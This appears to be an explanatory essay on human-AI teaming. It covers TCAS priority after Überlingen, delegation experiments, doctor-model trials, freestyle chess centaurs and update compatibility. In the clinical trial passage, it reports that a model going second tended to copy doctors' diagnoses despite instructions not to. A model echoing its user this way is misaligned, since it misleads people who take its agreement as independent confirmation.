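The controller planned for the Tupolev to descend while the Boeing stayed level. TCAS required the Tupolev to climb while the Boeing descended. Either plan would probably have prevented the collision. The controller acted too late to preserve the required separation, but the Tupolev had descended 1,110 feet by impact, so it would have passed well below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet. Instead, the Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

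Poor communication contributed to the collision. The controller didn't know that TCAS had issued any advisories. The Boeing's crew took 23 seconds after the advisory to report its descent, because the copilot was away from his seat and the radio frequency was busy, and the controller missed the message. But the Tupolev's crew had heard both instructions and discussed the conflict, and they had no clear rule for choosing between them. The wording of their operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, and the BFU found the international rules incomplete and partly contradictory.

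### Why TCAS now has priority

Three months after the collision, the BFU recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) require pilots to follow a resolution advisory even if a controller tells them to do something else. ICAO's procedures now require this, unless obeying would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports an advisory, the controller has to stop directing that aircraft's flight path until the crew reports that the conflict is over. The BFU acknowledged, in a passage quoted by FlightGlobal, that pilots might therefore have to depart from a controller's instructions and from general right-of-way rules.

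The rule's main benefit is that both crews follow the same plan, so it helps even if TCAS is not always the better judge. Giving the controller priority would also have provided a single plan, but a controller has to notice the conflict, instruct the crews one after the other by radio, and work from a radar picture that may be several seconds old. At Überlingen the aircraft were closing at more than 360 metres per second. The two TCAS units issued their advisories simultaneously, one to climb and the other to descend.

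A clear rule can still fail if people don't follow it. In a later incident that Swiss authorities investigated, one crew obeyed its advisory at first, then followed the controller's instructions instead. The two aircraft came within 50 feet of each other vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally. The BFU also recommended developing automatic links that would show advisories to controllers, which would reduce contradictory instructions.

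### A faultless partner that gets in the way

At Überlingen, the controller's mistake started the conflict. A team can also perform poorly when the machine makes no mistakes and has the same goal as its partner. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, studied this with a computer game in which a person and a software agent searched nine rooms for coloured blocks and delivered them in a set order. The players couldn't see each other, and each could see only the blocks in the room they were in. The agent remembered everything it had seen and carried out every task efficiently. It reported when it had finished a task, but nothing else.

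Twenty-four students played the game once at each of four levels of autonomy:

| Level | What the person tells the agent to do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Single actions, such as going to a room, entering it or picking up a block |
| 2 | Combined actions, such as going to a room and entering it |
| 3 | Find or deliver a colour, with the agent choosing where to look |
| 4 | Achieve the goal, with the agent deciding everything else |

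As autonomy increased, the students gave fewer commands and found the agent less demanding, but they also found it harder to tell what it was doing. At level 4, both players sometimes carried blocks of the same colour, so one of them wasted effort. This hardly ever happened at the other levels. The agent also blocked its partner from entering a room far more often at level 4. The students lost ten blocks by dropping them in the hallway or delivering them in the wrong order. Five of these losses came at level 4, although that level required the least work from the students.

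Average completion times improved with autonomy up to a point and then got worse, as Johnson and colleagues had predicted, but the differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.20). They also report that 83% of the students were not fastest at level 4. This is weak evidence, because 75% would be expected if all four levels were equally good. The experiment clearly shows that coordination errors increased, but not that they slowed the teams down. The agent never played alone, so it is unknown whether the teams did better than their best member.

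The experiment also doesn't show that autonomy itself is harmful, because Johnson and colleagues deliberately left out anything that would have helped the players coordinate. One could test an equally autonomous agent that displays the colour it is carrying. If the duplicated work disappeared, the cause would be the missing information.

### Observable, predictable and directable

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) proposes three requirements for members who depend on each other. Each should be *observable*, so the other can see what it is doing and what it knows. Each should also be *predictable* enough for the other to plan around its actions, and *directable*, so the other can influence what it does.

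In the block game, the agent would be more observable if it displayed the colour it was working on. It would be more predictable if it always took the next colour in the sequence, and its partner could then safely look for the one after. It would be more directable if its partner could tell it to leave the red block alone. Any one of these changes would probably prevent most of the duplicated work, so a designer may not need all three.

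The most important requirement depends on the task. The crews of two aircraft about to collide have no time to negotiate, so each must be able to predict what the other will do. In slower work, people can correct a surprising partner if they can see what it is doing. The pilots at Nagoya could disconnect the autopilot at any time, but this was of little use because they hadn't noticed how far it had moved the stabiliser.

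### Too rigid or too loose

Too much predictability can also be a problem. In experiments by Mustafa Demir, Nancy Cooke and colleagues, teams of three flew a simulated drone to photograph targets. One member piloted the drone, another planned the route and the third operated the camera, and they communicated by text message. The pilot was a computer program, called a *synthetic teammate*, in some teams, another inexperienced participant in others, and in the rest a trained experimenter who passed on information at the right moments.

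The teams with the program scored about the same overall as the teams of inexperienced people, but they photographed individual targets less efficiently. The program could exchange the necessary messages, but it was poor at anticipating what its teammates would need. A good human pilot might tell the photographer about a change of altitude before being asked, whereas the program's teammates more often had to request such information.

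Demir, Cooke and colleagues also measured how regular each team's pattern of messages was over time. The teams with the program tended to be the most rigid, and the inexperienced human teams the least stable. The teams with the trained experimenter fell in between and performed best. Very rigid and very unstable teams both tended to do poorly, presumably because a team needs some routine but must depart from it when a target is unexpected or equipment fails.

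This is only suggestive evidence that moderate flexibility improves performance. The trained experimenter was also better at the job, which could explain both the moderate pattern and the high scores. A stronger test would use the same program in every team and vary only how strictly it followed a routine.

### Who should hand over the difficult cases?

Coordination also includes deciding who handles which case. The 2026 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found more synergy in experiments that divided the work, but that doesn't show who should divide it. *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019) compared a person who could hand cases to a machine with a machine that could hand cases to a person.

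The task was to classify 100 pictures of everyday objects and animals, with ten possible answers for each. The machine was an image classifier, and the 449 participants were online workers. Participants who could delegate knew the machine's overall accuracy but didn't see its answers. The machine handed a picture to a person when its estimated chance of being right was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone.

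| Arrangement | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People decide what to hand to the machine | 74.0% |
| Machine alone | 77.0% |
| Machine decides what to hand to people | 87.0% |
| Perfect choice between the two for every picture | 89.9% |

When people delegated, they did slightly better than people alone, though the difference could be due to chance. They did worse than the machine. When the machine delegated, the pair beat its best member by ten points. Of the 146 pairs, only three did worse than the machine alone.

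A simple formula helps to explain the difference. Let A be the accuracy of whoever does the delegating, and d the share of cases handed over. On those cases, let a be the accuracy the delegator would have had, and b the accuracy of the partner. The team's accuracy is

T = A + d(b − a)

To delegate well, a person has to know which tasks she is likely to get wrong. Suppose she would get 72 of 100 pictures right, and hands 20 of them at random to a machine that is right 77% of the time. On average, she would have got 14.4 of those 20 right and the machine gets 15.4, so the team gets only one more picture right than she would alone. If she instead hands over 20 pictures of which she would have got only 8 right, and the machine gets 14 of them right, the team gets six more right, for a total of 78.

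The machine's confidence scores averaged 76.9%, very close to its actual accuracy, and it did well by handing the pictures with low scores to people. People delegated sensibly when pictures were fairly easy. But among pictures that fewer than 70% of people could classify, how often they delegated was unrelated to how hard the picture was.

Fügener and colleagues checked whether people simply lacked a good strategy or disliked using the machine. In a second experiment, with 453 people, participants rated their certainty from 1 to 4. Some received advice to delegate unless they were at 4, and for others this happened automatically:

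| Condition | Pictures delegated | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 13% | 74.8% |
| Advice to delegate when unsure | 34% | 76.7% |
| Automatic delegation when unsure | 34% | 77.5% |

People delegated more than twice as often, so they were evidently willing to follow the advice. But even when delegation was automatic, they only did as well as the machine alone. Fügener and colleagues conclude that people lacked *metaknowledge*, meaning knowledge of what they know and don't know.

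People did have some metaknowledge, though. Without advice, they were right on 87% of the pictures they kept and rated 4, but on only 43% of those they rated 1. The gain may also have been small because the machine struggled with many of the pictures that people found hard. Delegating those pictures would help little, even if people knew their own limits well.

### How far the result carries over

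In these experiments, people in the machine-led condition classified all 100 pictures, and the researchers afterwards kept only their answers for the pictures the machine would have handed over. Someone who actually received nothing but difficult pictures all day might find the work more interesting, or might get tired and careless.

The machine had also trained on similar pictures, which made its confidence unusually reliable. Fügener and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with blurrier pictures, on which the machine's accuracy fell to 54% and people's was 48%. With a suitable threshold, letting the machine delegate still raised accuracy to about 63%. This suggests that delegation can still help when the machine is considerably less accurate. It would not help when a machine's confidence does not predict its errors, as with GPT-5-mini on the deception questions that Xu and colleagues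 used.

Seeing how the machine performs may not be enough to teach people to delegate better. In another of the experiments, participants learned the right answer and the machine's answer after every picture, but this changed neither their accuracy nor how often they delegated. *Enhancing AI Use*, a later study that also used pictures, found that showing people both the machine's certainty before they decided and its result afterwards helped the team. Showing only one of these had no benefit or even made the team do worse.

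According to the study's supplement, people delegated about 20% of the pictures when they had neither kind of information and about 29% when they had both. They were also better at choosing which pictures to delegate when they had both. The combined benefit was clear only in the second half of the 100 pictures, so people seem to need practice.

Delegation can also go in both directions. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments, describes conditional delegation, in which the team decides in advance which kinds of cases the machine can be trusted with and sends the rest to a person. People then judge the machine's limits once, with time to think, instead of judging their own limits on every case.

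### Should the doctor or the machine go first?

If both members look at the same case, someone has to decide which gives its view first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested two orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, with 70 doctors and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions for working with clinicians. They used the same written cases and scoring as the trial by Goh and colleagues, in which access to GPT-4 barely improved doctors' work.

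One group of doctors saw the model's analysis before giving their own. The other group first wrote down their answers, then pasted them into the system with the case and received the model's analysis. The system could also compare the two analyses, point out disagreements and discuss them with the doctor.

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary reference sources | 75% |
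| Doctor first, then model | 82% |
| Model first, then doctor | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

Both groups did better than doctors without the model. The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. Doctors who saw the model's view first did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient. However, this was one of several comparisons, and its interval runs from 1 to 16 points. Neither group outscored the model alone, though the differences were not statistically significant.

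The gains over doctors without the model may have several causes. Everett and colleagues credit the structured way of working, which made the doctors paste in the complete case so that the model had all the facts. But these doctors were also more used to AI. In this trial 8% had never used such a model before, compared with 32% in the earlier one.

When the model went second, it was more likely to repeat the doctor's diagnoses, even though it had been instructed to disregard the doctor's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases where the doctor went first, but in only 3% where the model went first. A doctor who asks for a second opinion in this way may take the model's agreement as confirmation when it has partly copied her.

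This is easy to fix. The software could have the model analyse the case before it receives the doctor's answers, and show her the result only after she has committed to her answers. The two opinions would then be independent of each other, and she would spend no extra time.

When the model answers first, it is harder to stop doctors from being swayed by it. It isn't clear that hospitals should try, since leaning towards a stronger model usually raises the score. But a hospital that wants an independent check on the model should have the doctor commit to an answer before seeing the model's.

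Even when doctors assessed the case first, seeing the model's view sometimes made their answers worse. After they saw it, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

### What coordination costs

Every way of coordinating takes time or attention. When the agent in the block game had the least autonomy, the students had to direct each of its movements while doing their own share of the work. With language models the effort is less visible. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) argues that when people don't produce something themselves, they spend part of the effort they save on planning, checking and deciding what to delegate.

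One can estimate when delegating saves time. Suppose a task takes a person D minutes. Explaining it to a machine takes s minutes and checking the result takes v. With probability p the result is good, and otherwise she has to do the whole task herself. On average, delegating takes s + v + (1 − p)D minutes, so it saves time only if

s + v < pD

Suppose a machine succeeds at a task 70% of the time, and a person needs 10 minutes to explain the task and 15 to check the result. If the task would take her an hour to do herself, she spends 25 minutes on delegating it and saves an average of 42 minutes of work. If it would take her half an hour, she spends the same 25 minutes to save an average of only 21, so she should do the work herself.

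The formula assumes that she notices every bad result and that a failed attempt is useless to her. It also shows why people may gain most by delegating long tasks. But longer tasks usually take longer to check, and *Metacognitive Scaffolds* points out that a machine working through many steps by itself gives its user fewer chances to intervene. A mistake in her first instructions then does more damage.

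People may also delegate too readily if they don't notice how much effort coordination takes. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) suggests that people may hand over more to an AI than to a colleague because they don't have to worry about imposing on it. A colleague's annoyance at a vague request can also warn them that it needs more thought, and they may not get that warning from an AI.

### When one member should work alone

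Sometimes a pair isn't worth having even if coordination is free. Fügener, Walzner and Gupta, in *Roles of AI in Collaboration with Humans*, derive a condition for when a machine alone is more accurate than a person with its advice. It uses *odds*, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so someone who is right 80% of the time has odds of 4. Let x be the share of the machine's wrong advice that the person rejects when her own answer was right, and y the share of its right advice that she rejects when her own answer was wrong. If their errors are independent, the machine should work alone when

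(machine's odds) / (person's odds) > x / y

In the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people rejected wrong advice about 80% of the time and right advice about 66% of the time, a ratio of about 1.2. A person who is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1 of being right. If she rejects advice at these rates, the machine does better without her once its own odds exceed about 4.8 to 1, which means being right about 83% of the time. An even smaller lead is enough if the two tend to make the same mistakes.

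This condition doesn't account for her time, and it applies separately to each type of case. A machine that should work alone on clear X-rays may need help with unusual ones.

In *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans*, Fügener, Walzner and Gupta (2025) study how to divide a limited amount of human time among many tasks. In data from people classifying images, the best plan gave the relatively easy tasks to the machine alone and the relatively difficult ones to people alone. The two worked together only on tasks where they were about equally good.

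An invented example shows why human time matters. A hospital has 100 easy scans and 100 hard ones, and its radiologists have time for 200 readings. On easy scans, a radiologist is right 96% of the time and the machine 98%. On hard scans, one radiologist is right 75% of the time, two working together 82%, and the machine 60%. If one radiologist reads each scan, they get 96 + 75 = 171 right. If the machine reads the easy scans alone and two radiologists read each hard one, the total is 98 + 82 = 180. Of the nine additional correct readings, two come from the machine's higher accuracy on easy scans and seven from the time it frees for radiologists to work together on the hard ones.

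The hospital loses those seven if it uses the machine to cut staff instead. The plan also depends on the machine sorting the scans correctly before anyone has read them, because no radiologist will see a tumour on a scan it has wrongly classed as easy.

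## Why the best human and the best computer need not make the best pair

If a person has to check a machine's work, the obvious plan is to hire the best person and buy the most accurate machine. But the most accurate machine may make errors that this person can't catch. In an invented example, a radiologist tries two programs on 100 scans each:

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Program right alone | 95 | 90 |
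| Errors she corrects | 0 | 8 |
| Right answers she spoils | 1 | 1 |
| Pair right | 94 | 97 |

Program A's only errors are missing a few faint tumours, which the doctor also misses. Program B makes twice as many errors, but most are obvious to her, such as an old scar marked as a tumour. She therefore does better with Program B, even though it is less accurate, and together they also do better than Program A alone.

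A team's score is the machine's score, plus the machine's errors that the person corrects, minus its correct answers that the person overturns. Comparing machines on their own measures only the machine's score. Alone, B scores 5 points lower than A, but the radiologist adds 7 points to B's score and takes 1 from A's, so the team with B scores 3 points higher. Likewise, a weaker radiologist whose errors differ from the program's may add more than an excellent one.

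### Kasparov's experiment

The best-known case for this idea comes from chess. In 1997 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to the IBM supercomputer Deep Blue. The next year, as he recalls in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), he played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, and each man used a PC running the chess program of his choice. The computers were meant to prevent blunders so that the players could concentrate on strategy.

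Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month before León, where they drew 3–3 with computers. Kasparov concluded that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculation. Ten games are weak evidence for this, and León doesn't show that either pair was better than its machine, because no computer played alone. But his explanation is plausible, and it would apply outside chess too, since part of what makes someone the best human may be a skill that the machine supplies to everyone who uses it.

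In 2005 the website Playchess held a *freestyle* tournament, in which players could use any help they liked. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three ordinary computers. In the final they beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had computers and a strong colleague to help him, by 2.5 to 1.5. Two versions of Hydra, a purpose-built chess machine with up to 32 processors, were eliminated before the quarter-finals.

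Cramton's rating was 1685 and Stephen's 1398, and some of their opponents had ratings about 1,000 points higher. The usual formula for the share of points that the weaker player can expect, with a rating gap of D, is

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

For a gap of 1,000 points this gives about 0.3%, so without computers the amateurs would have had almost no chance.

In *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth*, Stephen and Cramton (2005) write that they usually began with two or three candidate moves, drawn from their own experience or from the engines (chess-playing programs). Each of them explored different continuations, and they then compared the promising ones in two engines, mainly Shredder and Fritz. They had studied which kinds of position each engine misjudged and had prepared their openings thoroughly. In the final's only decisive game, they played an opening that Stephen had tried in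 hundreds of online games, and on the 23rd move they rejected the choice of nearly every engine.

In a much-quoted conclusion, Kasparov wrote that a weak human with a machine and a better process had beaten a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, a strong human with a machine and a worse process.

### What one tournament can show

The tournament is good evidence that engines can make up for an enormous gap in chess skill, but much weaker evidence that the amateurs' process was better than the grandmasters'.

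The winner of the final won one game and drew three. About half the games in these events were draws. If two equal teams draw half their games, each game is like two coin tosses worth half a point each, and a four-game match is like eight tosses. Eight tosses split evenly 27% of the time, so a match between two equal teams would have a winner 73% of the time.

The amateurs won earlier rounds too, but one of the eight quarter-finalists had to win the tournament, and each would have had a one-in-eight chance if all eight had been equally good. Stephen and Cramton also admit that they reached a probably lost position in an earlier match.

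"Process" also covers several things. The amateurs had three computers, more than one engine, prepared openings and a knowledge of the engines' weaknesses, and any of these might explain their win. One could separate their effects by giving grandmasters the same computers and openings and seeing whether the amateurs still won.

Their later results were mixed. In June 2007 ZackS, as the team called itself, finished 54th out of 112. In April 2008 Cramton, playing under another name, finished eighth out of more than 90 and qualified for the final. They were probably very good at this kind of chess, but not reliably better than everyone else.

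### As the engines grew stronger

Engines playing alone soon did better. A team that relied on Hydra won the second tournament, in April 2006. Vasik Rajlich came second with the help of Rybka, an engine he had written, and Rybka playing alone came third. Nickel (2006) reports in *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament* that the organisers planned to lengthen the games from 45 to 60 minutes per player, so that people could contribute more against engines playing alone.

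By June 2007, about half of the entrants let their engines play alone. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) lists ten qualifiers for the final, including five engines playing alone. One of these, a copy of Rybka on 32 processors, won the qualifying stage, and no grandmaster got through. Engines alone made up about the same share of the finalists as of the entrants, which suggests that a human partner made little difference on average at this stage.

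In the final, the engine that had won the qualifying stage came sixth, and Rajlich won with his wife Iweta, also a strong player. This may show that people still added something. They had three weeks to prepare for an opponent they now knew about, and an engine left to itself would not prepare. But Rajlich may also have had a better version of Rybka than anyone else.

*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that human-machine teams won all eight tournaments of this series, which ended in 2008. In 2017 an engine playing alone won a freestyle tournament with $20,000 in prizes, and the best human-machine team came third.

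Tournament results can hardly show whether a person still adds anything to a top engine, because each player plays only eight or nine games. If half of all games are draws, the result of a single game typically varies by about 0.35 points around its average. It would then take about 1,250 games, with the same engine and hardware on both sides, to tell a team that scores 52% against its own engine from one that scores 50%.

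Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, classified 84 recent chess studies and found that only seven measured how well people and machines perform together. They cite a 2023 study by Sebastian Krakowski and colleagues that compared ordinary, computer-assisted and engine-only tournaments. Once strong engines were involved, ordinary chess skill was a weaker predictor of who would win, and skill at choosing and configuring the engines began to matter. So a person today probably adds little by overruling a top engine's moves, but may still help by choosing and configuring the engine before the game.

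### When a better machine makes a worse team

Stephen and Cramton relied on knowing where their engines went wrong. That kind of knowledge can become worthless overnight if the machine changes.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues tested this with a game in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019). Online workers had to decide whether objects were defective, with advice from a program called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. They could instead have the correct answer computed for them, but this earned nothing. Marvin's errors followed a rule, such as always being wrong about blue squares, so workers could learn when to distrust it.

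Halfway through the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. Some workers got a new version that made no new kinds of error, and their scores improved. Others got a version that made errors on objects Marvin had previously got right, and they did worse than if Marvin had never improved.

The payoffs show how large the damage can be. A worker who knows exactly which 20 objects in 100 Marvin gets wrong accepts its other 80 answers and earns $3.20. Suppose the new Marvin makes only 15 errors, but all of them are on objects she trusts. If she keeps to her old rule, she accepts 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones:

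65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents

Once she has learned the new pattern, she can earn $3.40, so the loss is temporary. How long it lasts depends on how quickly she finds out about errors. Workers in the game learned the correct answer after every object, but a doctor may wait months for it, and there may be another update by then.

Bansal and colleagues define the *compatibility* of an update as the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right. In this example it is 65 out of 80, or 81%. They trained simple models on data about reoffending, credit and deaths in hospital, first with 200 examples and then with 5,000. The larger training set always improved accuracy, but compatibility was often low. For one model of hospital deaths it was 40%. These figures may exaggerate the problem for mature products, since a model trained on 200 examples is bound to change a lot.

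Their remedy is to give extra weight in training to cases that the old version got right. If L is the usual penalty for an error, the penalty on those cases becomes

(1 + λ)L

With λ = 2, a new error counts three times as much as an old one. A moderate λ improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but near-perfect compatibility reduced accuracy more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) found that tailoring an update to each user can improve this trade-off, though the benefit varied widely between users.

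Compatibility isn't always worth having. If an update stops a program from missing tumours but makes it raise a few new false alarms, a hospital should install it and tell the radiologists what has changed.

### Training a machine for the team's score

A developer could go further and train the machine for the team's result from the start. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, tried this with a simulated user who either accepts the machine's answer or solves the case herself. A right decision earns 1 point, a wrong one costs β points, and solving a case costs λ points of effort. If she solves a case correctly with probability a, she should accept the machine's answer when its confidence is at least

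a − λ/(1 + β)

In most of the experiments she never made mistakes, λ was 0.5 and β was 1, so she accepted the machine's answers when its confidence was 75% or more. She ignored answers below that threshold, so it made no difference whether they were right.

With these values, a less accurate machine can be more useful. Suppose one machine is right on 90 cases in 100 but is confident about only 50, of which it gets 48 right. She solves the other 50 herself, and the team earns 48 − 2 + 50 × 0.5 = 71 points. Another machine is right on 85 cases but is confident about 70, of which it gets 69 right. That team earns 69 − 1 + 30 × 0.5 = 83 points.

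Training such a machine proved difficult. Bansal and colleagues tried it with data on credit, reoffending and hospital deaths. They trained the machine to raise an expected score, based on the probability it gave to the right answer, and this score usually rose. But the points that the simulated user would actually have earned fell on all four sets of real data.

On the reoffending data and one of the credit datasets, the new team earned exactly 0.5 points per case, which is what the user earns by solving every case herself. Apparently the training had made the machine so unsure that she never accepted its advice. This looked like an improvement by the expected score, although the original machine had been saving her effort.

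Bansal and colleagues searched exhaustively through very simple models and found some that earned more points than the most accurate one, but on the real data the gains were below 0.01 points per case. The most accurate model therefore need not make the best team, though these experiments give little reason to expect large benefits in practice from choosing a different one.

### Engines that suit a weaker partner

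Chess engines provide stronger evidence. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) paired strong engines with a weak-amateur version of Maia, an engine trained to imitate human players. In one format, a coin toss before each move decided whether the strong engine or Maia played it. In the other, called hand and brain, the strong engine named a type of piece and Maia chose the move.

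The usual strong partner was Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself. Hamade and colleagues built three alternatives that took the weak partner, Maia, into account. One searched ahead using Maia's evaluation of moves. Another simulated which player might move next and what they would play. The third was a version of Leela trained in the team formats.

All three engines were better partners than Leela. The simulating engine's team scored 66% against Leela's team in the coin-toss format, and the team with the engine that used Maia in its search scored 60% in hand and brain. In ordinary chess against Leela, the same two engines scored 14% and less than 1%. Weakness alone doesn't explain why they were better partners, because Maia is also weaker than Leela and was a poor replacement for it.

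Hamade and colleagues also measured how much each move reduced a team's chance of winning, in percentage points:

| Average loss per move | Leela's team | Simulating engine's team |
|---|---|---|
| Strong engine's moves | 1.16 | 1.37 |
| Maia's moves | 4.21 | 3.37 |

The simulating engine played slightly worse than Leela, but its partner played much better than Leela's. This is the same trade-off as in the example of the two programs. However, part of the difference came from luring the other team's Maia into mistakes. Medicine has no opponent to trick, so the benefit there might be smaller.

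The partner was also a program rather than a person, though good players seem to make similar adjustments. Hamade and colleagues mention that when the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura is the brain for a weaker player, he often avoids the best move in favour of one his partner can handle.

Later work suggests why people need such adjustments. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026) looked at opening positions that a strong engine rates as exactly even. Human results from these positions were uneven, and too consistently so to be chance. The rating is based on both sides continuing to play like an engine. When people have to find the moves themselves, an "equal" position may be much harder for one side. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that engine ratings often have limited practical value for people, and recommends adapting them for weaker players.

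### When one member is far stronger

Shoresh and Loewenstein studied what happens to a pair as the gap between its members grows. They teamed Maia, this time at the level of a strong amateur, with versions of Leela. If both engines preferred the same move, the team played it. If not, a "manager" chose between the two moves. Each team played 1,000 games against another engine, Stockfish. When Maia and Leela were about equally strong, the results were:

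| Player or manager | Share of points |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 35% |
| Maia alone | 40% |
| Team, with a strong engine as manager | 48% to 50% |
| Team, with a manager trained on the team's results | 54% |
| Team, with a manager that could simulate the opponent's replies | 80% |

The strong engine would have scored 94% if it had played the games itself with its deepest search, but it was only a moderately good manager. It probably rated each move by how well it could have played on from there, rather than how well Maia and Leela would. The trained manager had much less chess knowledge and wasn't given the two suggested moves, but it had learned which partner to rely on in which positions.

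With a somewhat stronger Leela, both kinds of manager still beat the best member, though by less. When the gap was larger, neither did. The manager that simulated the opponent's replies still made large gains, apparently because Maia contributed a few very important moves. Shoresh and Loewenstein take this as a sign of unused potential, which may be too generous, since any manager that can foresee an opponent's replies will benefit from having a second move to choose from. Pairing Leela with a slightly randomised copy of itself would show how much of the gain came from Maia's human-like judgment.

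Ciancarini and Pareschi argue that once a machine is far better than a person at a particular decision, the person has few chances to improve its choices and many to make them worse. They call human intervention at that point an "asymmetric error channel". Vaccaro and colleagues' results, when split by whether the human or the machine was better alone, fit this view. So do the 2026 studies by Everett and colleagues and by Chanda and colleagues, in which doctors with a model's help scored lower than the model alone.

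A stronger machine may also lead its human partner to make less effort. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed job applications with AI help. Those with the better AI read the applications less carefully and did worse than those whose AI was deliberately imperfect. A widening gap can apparently hurt a team either because people reject good advice, as the clinicians did, or because they work less carefully, as these recruiters did.

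The opposing view is that a machine can be better than people on average and still be worse at some things. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* credits human scientists with unwritten practical knowledge of experiments and a better sense of which questions are important. *Effective Generative AI* (2024) cites work in which experts' intuition and an algorithm together beat both the best algorithm and the best experts. Even superhuman programs have weaknesses. Shoresh and Loewenstein mention a program that researchers trained to exploit those of a superhuman Go engine. People could easily beat this program, but it still beat the engine.

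The 2026 study of safety questions also supports this view, because people knew the answers to many questions the AI got wrong, though no method could reliably use that knowledge.

These two views conflict less than they seem to, because a person can contribute knowledge without being free to overrule the machine at will. Suppose a program is right about 980 of 1,000 patients, and in 10 of its 20 errors the doctor knows a decisive fact that the program lacks. If she can overrule it whenever she likes, she corrects those 10 but might change 15 right answers to wrong ones, leaving 975 right. If she can overrule it only by naming a fact it didn't have, she might change just 3 right answers to wrong ones, leaving 987 right. Better still, she could enter the fact and run the program again.

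This doesn't work for knowledge she can't put into words, and it doesn't settle whose goals count. Chess is unusually favourable to the machine because everyone agrees on what winning means. A patient may prefer a shorter life without surgery to a longer one with it, and a more accurate prediction of survival doesn't determine which she should choose.

Ciancarini and Pareschi expect people's contribution to shift from making individual decisions to setting goals and choosing and supervising tools. They seem right about goals, but the rest is less certain. In Shoresh and Loewenstein's experiment, a trained network could choose between the team's members, though only for the teammates and opponent it had trained with.

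Knowledge of rare cases may also fade if people stop using it. Margondai and colleagues discuss a study of 19 experienced doctors who looked for growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. After AI became routine at their hospitals, the doctors found such a growth in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% before. Critics point out that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect this rate, so the doctors may not have lost any skill. A hospital that relies on its doctors to catch what the AI misses could check whether they are losing skill by regularly giving them some cases without it.
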